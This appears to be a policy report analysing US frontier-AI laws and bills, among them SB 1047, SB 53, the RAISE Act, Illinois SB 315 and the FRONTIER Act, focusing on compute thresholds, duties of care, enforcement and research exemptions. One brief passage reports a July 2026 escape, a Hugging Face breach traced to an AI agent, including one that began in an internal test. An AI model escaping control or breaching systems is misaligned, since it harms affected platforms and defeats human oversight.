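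Under the committee's text, every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol before training. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to name specific tests and the results that would be sufficient for this assurance. The developer had to give the protocol to the Frontier Model Division and assess the trained model before using or releasing it. It then had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of release and every year afterwards. From 2028, it would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release.

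The rule forgiving good-faith errors was removed along with the exemption it belonged to. The committee also replaced the ban on starting a risky training run with a duty to take other reasonable measures. The new text prohibited outright the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Earlier drafts had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model, and the staff, after consulting Merriam-Webster, worried that a company could comply merely by trying not to.

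The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and legislators amended it again the next day. Reasonable assurance remained the standard until August.

### The August amendments

Wiener announced the last large set of changes on 15 August. The bill would now require developers to take reasonable care instead of providing reasonable assurance. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that developers would also submit ordinary statements about their safety testing instead of sworn ones. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that false statements would still have had consequences under existing California law on giving false documents to a public agency.

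The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, after complaints about its overhead. Developers would send their documents to the Attorney General. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the guidance was not mandatory. The April version required developers to implement all guidance and best practice, while the final text required them to "consider" it.

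The California Legislature's final text set out the following duties. Before it began to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- take reasonable cybersecurity precautions against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
- build the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol that described its precautions, its testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown;
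- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, publish a redacted copy and review it every year;
- take reasonable care to put in place any other appropriate measures against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
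- keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards;
- take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model.

Once the model was in use, a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

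The final text kept the ban, which covered release and the developer's own use of the model where there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. As worded, the ban applied whether or not the developer had found the risk, so a developer that tested carefully but missed the danger could have met its duty of care and still broken the ban. Covington's blog Inside Global Tech describes the ban more narrowly, as applying when the developer's assessment finds such a risk.

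Legislators narrowed the ban in other ways as the bill advanced. The April text applied the ban if someone "may be able to" use the model to cause a critical harm. By June the risk had to be that the model "can" cause or enable one, and by August that it "will" cause or "materially" enable one. But the later drafts were stricter on some points. The June committee's ban applied only to commercial or public use, while the final one also covered most of the developer's internal use. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, although a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release.

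### Enforcement before any harm

Developers and legislators also disagreed about what the state could do to a careless company whose model had not yet hurt anyone. In July 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed amendments in a letter to Wiener. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state should not enforce its own choice of precautions before any harm occurred. It wanted the bill to focus on holding developers liable for catastrophes that had happened. Courts would then consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill.

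The Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, had warned that governments will almost certainly act too late if they wait for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI. Senate staff quoted that warning in April, and supporters of earlier enforcement could cite it. Damages are also a poor deterrent when the developer could not pay them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill and thought the state needed more power to check companies beforehand. It asked legislators to let the Frontier Model Division carry out audits or to require independent ones.

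Wiener accepted much, but not all, of what Anthropic proposed. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, citing TechCrunch, reports that many of the August changes followed the company's suggestions. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support.

Between the June and final texts, the amendments changed the Attorney General's power to sue in a more complicated way than just limiting it to lawsuits after a disaster.

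| Remedy | Text of 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction (a court order to act or stop acting) | Only after death, injury, theft or damage to property, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety | Available without a special condition in the bill, under California's general rules |
| Shutdown of the model or deletion of its weights | Named as possible orders, with limits before 2026 | Not named, though a court could grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate |
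| Civil penalty | For any violation from 2026 | From 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or was itself an imminent threat to public safety |
| Damages, including punitive damages | For violations from July 2025 | Available, with punitive damages under California's general rules |

Suppose that in 2026 a developer wrote a thin protocol and skipped its most important tests, but nothing had yet gone wrong. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty, but could have obtained an injunction only by showing an imminent threat. Under the final text, he could have sought an injunction, but could have sought a penalty only if the violation was itself an imminent threat. The injunction would have been difficult to get because, according to the August overview, California courts grant one only against a wrongful act that threatens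 irreparable injury.

The Attorney General could still have discovered the problem. He could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report, and he would have received the incident reports and yearly statements. Employees would have been protected from retaliation for reporting violations to him, or for reporting an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. So the final bill kept a good deal of supervision before harm occurred but removed most of the punishment.

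SB 1047's penalties were modest. They were capped at 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the smallest the bill covered, the maximum first penalty would have been $10 million. A developer could have saved money by paying that penalty instead of buying a $20 million safeguard, so any real deterrent would have come from damages and the possibility of a court order.

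### Whether reasonable care was weaker than reasonable assurance

Brookings judged that "reasonable assurance" probably required a higher standard of care than "reasonable care", but that reasonable care was much better established, after centuries of court decisions. It expected the switch to reasonable care to reduce rigour in safety but increase legal certainty.

Reasonable assurance describes how confident a developer's evidence should make people about the model. Auditors use the same phrase for the high, though not absolute, confidence they need before they approve a company's accounts. Reasonable care describes how the developer behaves. A developer that does everything a careful company would do has taken reasonable care, but it has not provided reasonable assurance if its evidence is still poor.

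Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models of a new and larger kind could give serious help with a biological weapon, and that the best available tests detect this ability in 80 of the 100 and raise no false alarms among the other 900. Then 920 models pass, and 20 of them are dangerous. A developer whose model has passed should therefore still assume about a 2% chance (20 ÷ 920) that it is dangerous.

A developer with these results could not have "reasonably excluded the possibility" of a hazardous capability, as the April text required. It would have been debatable whether a 2% chance was compatible with reasonable assurance, since the definition did not require certainty but set no numerical threshold. Under reasonable care, a court would ask what a careful developer would do next. That developer might commission more tests or restrict access to the model. Because the potential harm is so great,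 a court applying Judge Learned Hand's comparison of burden and risk might also require the developer to keep the model off the market. Reasonable care could therefore be as demanding as reasonable assurance, but only if a court agreed that the risk justified the extra precaution.

The clearest loss was in the testing rules. The June committee's text required the developer to write down before training which test results would be good enough. The final text required only a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. A developer that sets the pass mark in advance cannot easily lower it when results arrive a week before launch. Under the final text, it could have waited to see the results before deciding whether they were good enough.

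The change made less difference at release. Under either standard, the bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a developer could not satisfy that ban by showing it had good procedures. Brookings is therefore probably right that the final bill was less strict, though mostly in what developers had to demonstrate before release and less in what they could lawfully release.

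### What the bill added to negligence law

Supporters of the final bill presented reasonable care as an existing duty, and California's Civil Code already required ordinary care. The phrase "reasonable care" alone would have added very little to existing law.

But the bill would also have changed who could sue, and when. The Attorney General could have sued over a missing protocol or an unsafe release before anyone was injured, although it was uncertain whether a court would grant an injunction. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue but preserved their existing rights. They would also have had better evidence, because the developer would have had to publish its protocol and keep records of its tests. The duty to make a model's actions traceable would have helped them prove causation.

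The bill also listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk.

These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", which is also how courts treat industry custom, so a court could have found that a company's protocol was as good as its rivals' and still inadequate. The considerations date from the April draft, which would have had the Frontier Model Division propose jury instructions based on a similar list.

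The bill also barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under it to customers. If a company had structured its subsidiaries to avoid liability unreasonably, and this would have kept the state from recovering what it was owed, the court had to hold the affiliated companies jointly responsible.

Critics thought the standard too vague to follow. In a letter to lawmakers reported by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made a similar point in April about "industry best practices", and wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute finished its work. Even the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who were sympathetic to the bill, warned that it used "reasonable" in so many definitions that people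 might struggle to interpret it.

Supporters fairly answered that negligence law is always this vague and that companies in every other industry live with it. But vagueness is more troublesome in a statute like SB 1047. A company facing a negligence claim argues about what was reasonable after an accident, when the facts are available. Under the bill, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement every year that the company had taken reasonable care against disasters that had never happened, in a field with few settled practices. The list of considerations would have helped somewhat, as would the yearly audits once auditors had seen several companies' protocols and could tell a thorough one from a poor one. The standard would still probably have taken years to become clear.

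### The veto

Newsom made two main arguments in his veto message of 29 September 2024, both summarised in Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. First, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

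In both arguments, Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. The changes that legislators had spent six months negotiating mostly concerned how much care a developer owed and when the state could step in, so he could have made both arguments just as well against the April draft.

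## Which models and developers are covered

SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act all came after the veto of SB 1047 and start from its size threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of them replace SB 1047's other test, the cost of training the model, with a test of the developer's finances.

The 10^26 threshold is older than SB 1047. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report their safety tests to the federal government, and Inside Global Tech notes that SB 1047 mirrored the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had adopted its threshold. The figure is the total number of operations used in training, although summaries sometimes wrongly give it as operations per second.

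### How the tests fit together

Under the three state laws, a model must first be a "foundation model", meaning its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and can adapt it to many tasks. A model that only predicts the weather is not covered, however much computing went into it. The developer then counts the operations in the original training run and adds those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

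A company can become a frontier developer under California's SB 53 before it finishes training a model. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the definition as covering anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, the computing used for training also had to be worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company that owned its chips would have used the same prices, even if its own costs were lower. According to Inside Global Tech, the cost test was meant to leave out small companies.

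The state laws now define a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, from all business, not just AI. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones need a safety framework. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California's legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while considering SB 53, to address opponents' concerns.

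The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies a developer as large only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a threshold for spending on AI over the previous 36 months. The spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so money for safety tests counts too. The developer checks both thresholds on the first day of every month.

| Text | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
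|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, worth more than $100 million | None |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| RAISE Act as signed | More than 10^26 operations, worth more than $100 million; or distilled from such a model with more than $5 million of computing | Large: more than $100 million spent in total on computing to train frontier models |
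| RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations, with some link to New York | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
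| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million | Offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | None |

The Anthropic entry comes from *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts of the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 and later turned into a draft bill for members of Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Unlike the other American texts, it applies to whoever operates a system and offers it to others, even if another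 company trained the model.

The RAISE Act's requirement of a connection to New York is easy to meet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law applies to models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the New York, California and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

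Affiliates matter because a rich parent company could otherwise put its laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. Illinois counts companies under common control "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a parent that owns its laboratory directly would not be the laboratory's affiliate. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might well interpret the definition to include direct control, but Congress could fix it by copying the Illinois wording.

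### What 10^26 operations cost

Most large training runs in recent years have used Nvidia's data-centre chips, of which the H100 is convenient for calculations. In theory, it can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a realistic figure is about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

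At that speed, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18, operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $139 million.

The rental price makes a large difference, and it varies with the provider, the length of the contract and the demand for chips.

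| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^25 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | $7 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $2 | $139 million | $14 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $3 | $208 million | $21 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $4 | $278 million | $28 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If computing power cost more than $1.44 an hour, any model that passed the first threshold would also have passed the second, so the cost test would have changed nothing. At lower prices, some models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have cost too little for the bill to cover.

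Faster arithmetic has the same effect as a lower price. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the laws count both kinds of operation equally. If a developer could use 8-bit numbers throughout and keep the chips equally busy, 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million at $2 an hour per chip, and SB 1047 would not have applied. Over several years, cheaper computing would probably have removed more and more models from the bill's coverage, even as models became more capable. The $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation.

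The AI Kill Switch Act relies on cost alone, so its coverage would change with the price of chips. If chip time cost $2 an hour, the threshold would be about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below the state threshold. At $4 an hour, it would be half that. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, but the AI Kill Switch Act uses the "prevailing market price", as determined by the secretary of homeland security, without giving a date. An unchanged system could therefore drop out of the law because chips had become cheaper.

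The Illinois General Assembly's text of a separate bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations *or* more than $100 million in computing, whereas SB 1047 required both. If computing costs $3 an hour, the Illinois bill would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which SB 1047 would have left out.

All these figures are for training alone and leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving customers, which can make a developer's total spending many times larger. The FRONTIER Act's spending test includes the salaries and experiments, so a company could reach $1 billion over three years even if each training run cost only a fraction of that.

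### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers to many questions. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. Companies use the method to make cheaper versions of their own models, and outsiders can use it on any model they can query, though the owner's terms of service may forbid it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small model can gain abilities from a large one that it would not easily have gained by itself. DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned other companies' smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model directly with reinforcement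 learning, without R1's answers, it solved only 47%. The test covered mathematics, not dangerous skills.

Under New York's RAISE Act as signed, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for distilled models was roughly 1/28 of the ordinary one.

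The clause covered less than it seemed to, because the Act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A small company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have produced a frontier model but, not being a large developer, would have had no duties under the Act. The clause therefore mainly covered the smaller versions that leading companies made of their own models. It would also not have covered DeepSeek's experiment, because R1 took far less than 10^26 operations to train.

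The March 2026 amendment removed the clause when it adopted California's definitions. SB 53, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act count toward a model's total any later training that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which covers further work on the same model. A distilled model starts from different weights, so the most natural reading is that the larger model's training does not count toward the distilled model's total. The developer of both would still have duties for the larger model, but its safety framework would not have to cover the smaller one.

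### The case for measuring compute

A developer knows in advance whether it will cross a training compute threshold, because it has to reserve chips and electricity and raise the money months ahead. Scores on tests of dangerous skills would come only after training. They also depend on how hard the testers try, and a company that wanted to avoid being covered by the law would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

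The amount of computing used is also hard to hide or dispute. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and their average speed, then check the result against invoices and logs. Disputes about the speed might change the total by 20% or 30%, which matters only near the threshold. SB 1047 would have added a check outside the company by requiring anyone operating a large computing cluster to assess whether a customer buying enough computing to train a covered model intended to do so.

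Small companies can seldom afford a training run that costs more than $100 million, so a compute threshold excludes most of them without any test of their finances. Crowell writes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

There is some evidence that danger appears first in the largest models. OpenAI, one of the biggest spenders on computing, reported that a model it built could help novices create biological threats. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) traces the July 2026 escape, a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, to an agent built on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one. But the largest companies also test their models more thoroughly and publish more of their findings, so a smaller developer might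 have an equally dangerous model without having noticed.

### Where the measure fails

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen). If that rate continues, a model as good as one that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, will need about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later.

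DeepSeek's V3 model fits the estimate. It came out in December 2024 and outperformed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on most standard tests. V3 uses 37 billion weights to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that the training used 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments.

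Reinforcement learning makes the count even less informative. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 mainly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this stage had cost about $294,000. R1 was much better than V3 at hard problems, but the extra training added only about 5% to the cost. The state laws count reinforcement learning, but in a case like this it hardly changes the total. Larger developers have since spent far more on this stage, so counting it may matter more for them.

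None of the laws count the computing used to run a model. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or try it many times and pick the best answer. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model at two settings. With the same weights, the model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at the lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A threshold based on training compute cannot account for this, because the user decides later how much computing to use. Any test done before release has the same problem, whether or not it measures compute.

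Some small models may be dangerous because they are specialised. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, was trained on DNA instead of text and can write new genetic sequences. By the rule of thumb, training its largest version took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the state threshold. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing pathogens, though no American law required this. Even a version trained with fifty times as many operations might fall outside the state laws, because a model that produces only DNA is arguably not "designed for generality of output". Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Later legislators did not copy it, so Newsom's complaint about specialised models remains largely unanswered.

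A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are well behind the frontier. Crowell cites analysts who project about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the capable models trained with less compute, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Training compute is still a reasonable way to choose which companies must examine their models, since the alternatives are harder to apply before training. But falling below the compute threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe. The revenue tests limit the harm from covering too many models, because a small company that crosses 10^26 operations in 2030 will only have to file a short report and report serious incidents. The state laws have no comparable safeguard for a dangerous model below the threshold.

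### Trying the definitions on three companies

A hypothetical company with 20 employees and $5 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model on a larger model's answers, using 3 × 10^24 operations at a cost of about $4 million. The model is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the company publishes the weights. None of the American texts in the table would apply. Even the RAISE Act as signed would not, because the computing cost less than $5 million. The EU's presumption would not apply either, but the European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities and reach. In the United States, the company would owe only the ordinary duty of care under negligence law, and it would have little money to compensate anyone it harmed.

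Suppose a retail chain with $50 billion in annual revenue trains one general model for customer service with 2 × 10^25 operations, for about $28 million. Its revenue doesn't bring it under the state laws, because they consider revenue only if a company is already a frontier developer. If it offers the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission because the model exceeds the EU's compute threshold, though it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Developers can't rebut the American thresholds in this way, though SB 1047's abandoned limited duty exemption would have allowed something similar.

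Suppose the retailer's next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and costs $167 million. The retailer would immediately become a large frontier developer in California, and in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect, because its grocery sales count as revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be in the lowest tier unless it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Anthropic's proposal would cover it only if it earned enough from AI or spent enough on it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover it only if it earned $500 million from the model. The states' revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply, while the federal proposals come closer to identifying companies whose main business is advanced AI.

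A research laboratory with no revenue could raise $3 billion, spend $1.5 billion on research within a year, and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. It would not be a large frontier developer under any of the state laws, so it would not need a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not class it as large either, because the Act requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, since spending more than $1 billion a year is enough, and SB 1047 would have covered it as well. The gap in the state laws is serious because a laboratory can do dangerous work long before it has a product. Legislators could close it by adding a spending test to those laws, and could close the same gap in the FRONTIER Act by replacing "and" with "or".

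A related weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act is that it might not cover a company's most advanced system before release, because an unreleased model earns no revenue. Broadband Breakfast raises this doubt about the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

### Who can change the thresholds

SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. If the agency did nothing, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, so even a compute threshold of 10^25 would not have covered DeepSeek's V3 or any other model trained for less than $100 million.

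An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to adjust which developers the law covered. The Assembly committee reports that legislators removed this power and instead told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes the same approach on a later schedule, with the state's emergency management agency including any recommended changes in yearly reports that start in January 2029. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, by then it would have fallen to about an eleventh of what it was when Governor Pritzker signed the law.

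According to Gluck, New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules directly, while California relies on recommendations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes this authority as a power to implement the law, for example by requiring more reports, and adds that the office will recommend updates to the Act from January 2028. The authority probably does not extend to the thresholds, because a regulator with general power to implement a statute cannot normally replace a number that the legislature wrote into it.

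Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The under secretary would review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Also under the bill, each threshold should be set to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

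These instructions conflict with the limit on the power. More efficient training methods can produce dangerous models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The under secretary could find that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now present catastrophic risk and still have no power to include them.

As drafted, the bill allows its thresholds to be raised but not lowered, so it can correct for covering too many models but not too few. This lets a start-up that plans a model below the compute threshold seek funding knowing that no official will extend the law to it halfway through training. It also leaves the decision to regulate more companies to Congress. Increases can also offset cheaper hardware and inflation, which push more ordinary developers over fixed thresholds. But the bill could protect small companies through its revenue and spending tests and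 still let the under secretary lower the compute threshold, perhaps with a longer notice period.

The limit would matter more if the federal law also displaced state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States would have little room to act on dangerous models below the federal threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November 2026 that would keep more protective state laws. No bill text had been published by 26 November. Under the outline, California could lower its own threshold even if the federal one only went up.

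The AI Kill Switch Act has the most flexible definitions. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could broaden or narrow them. The secretary would consider the cost to small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how companies release the weights. This would let the law keep up with the technology, but companies could not be sure from one year to the next whether they were covered, and a new administration could narrow the definitions until they covered almost no one.

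The European Commission can also raise or lower the EU's threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states may block. Its power to designate individual models is probably more useful, because it can cover a small model that proves dangerous without lowering the threshold for every other developer. The American texts include no such power, but a legislature that wanted to keep the 10^26 threshold could add it. The legislature would have to specify what evidence the regulator needed to designate a model, because the developer of a small model may have done few tests and the regulator would often learn of the danger only after release.

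## Exemptions for universities and scientific research

A university that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations meets the same compute test as a company. Legislators who want to spare academic work can exempt institutions, as New York does for its colleges and universities, or exempt scientific research whoever carries it out, as the European Union does. An institutional exemption is easy to check because accreditation is public, but it doesn't cover a charity that does the same research. An exemption by purpose treats both institutions alike, but someone has to decide what a model is for, and that purpose can change after training.

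### New York's exemption for its universities

The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, put the exemption in its definition of a large developer. Under the New York State Senate's text, accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. The exemption therefore covered only a university's research, not its other activities. If a university trained a frontier model to study how the model reasons, the Act would not apply to the study, but the exemption would not cover the university later selling hospitals access to the model.

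The March 2026 amendment moved the exemption to a separate list of exceptions and narrowed it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts only colleges and universities "in New York State". The signed text would have exempted Stanford as well as New York University. Under the amended text, Stanford would have to comply if people in New York could use its model. A court might ask whether New York can favour its own universities, since the US Constitution limits state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce.

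The research must now also be "regarding artificial intelligence models". Computer scientists who study how a language model works clearly meet this requirement. A chemistry department that trains a general model and uses it to look for new catalysts may not, because it is doing research with a model rather than about one. Neither version of the Act defines academic research.

The amendment added an exemption for Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes that share a computing centre in Buffalo. This exemption is broader than the one for universities because it has no "to the extent" clause. But it covers only the consortium, so a company that trained a model on Empire AI's machines would still have to comply.

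Public universities may not need the exemption. Both versions define a "person" with a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", and only a person can be a developer. The State University of New York is part of the state government, so it could argue that the Act does not apply to it even when it sells a product. That argument might fail, because the list also includes corporations, and the university is legally a corporation.

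An exempt university still owes the ordinary duty of care under negligence law. Both versions state that they do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

### Research as a purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion applies to any developer, so a company's laboratory can use it, but it does not cover a model that a university builds for administrative work. The developer must make the model for research and use it only for research.

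The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it, justify the research exemption as respecting the freedom of science. Recital 25 adds that an ordinary AI product, such as a commercial chatbot, remains regulated when a scientist uses it. If research produces a model that the developer then puts on the market, the normal rules apply from that point. Recital 109 says that people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for such models, though it encourages them to do so. Article 2(8) contains a separate exclusion for research and testing before release.

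"Sole purpose" is a demanding test, and the Act does not define scientific research. A team may train a model out of curiosity and hope to license it later, and Article 2(6) does not specify how much that hope matters. In November 2025, the European Commission announced that it would write guidelines on the research exclusions. On a related point, its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market.

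### American texts without an exemption

California's SB 53 has no exemption like New York's, as both Morrison Foerster and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) point out. California instead plans to offer academics computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster at the University of California for researchers and start-ups. The law requires a consortium to design the cluster, but only once the legislature has provided the money.

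Illinois's law closely resembles those of California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes. But the two older laws treat universities differently, so the resemblance does not settle how Illinois's law treats them.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, has no exemption for universities or for research. The U.S. House text defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and does not limit "entity" to private bodies. A university in the lowest tier would have to publish a report when it deployed a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas New York's law counts it only if it results in death or injury. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day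 counted as a separate violation. The commerce secretary could suspend the university's development of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

If Congress passed the bill with its original preemption clause, New York's exemption would lose most of its value. The federal law would replace the state duties from which New York universities are exempt with federal duties that carry no such exemption.

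### Hard cases

The following cases all involve a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

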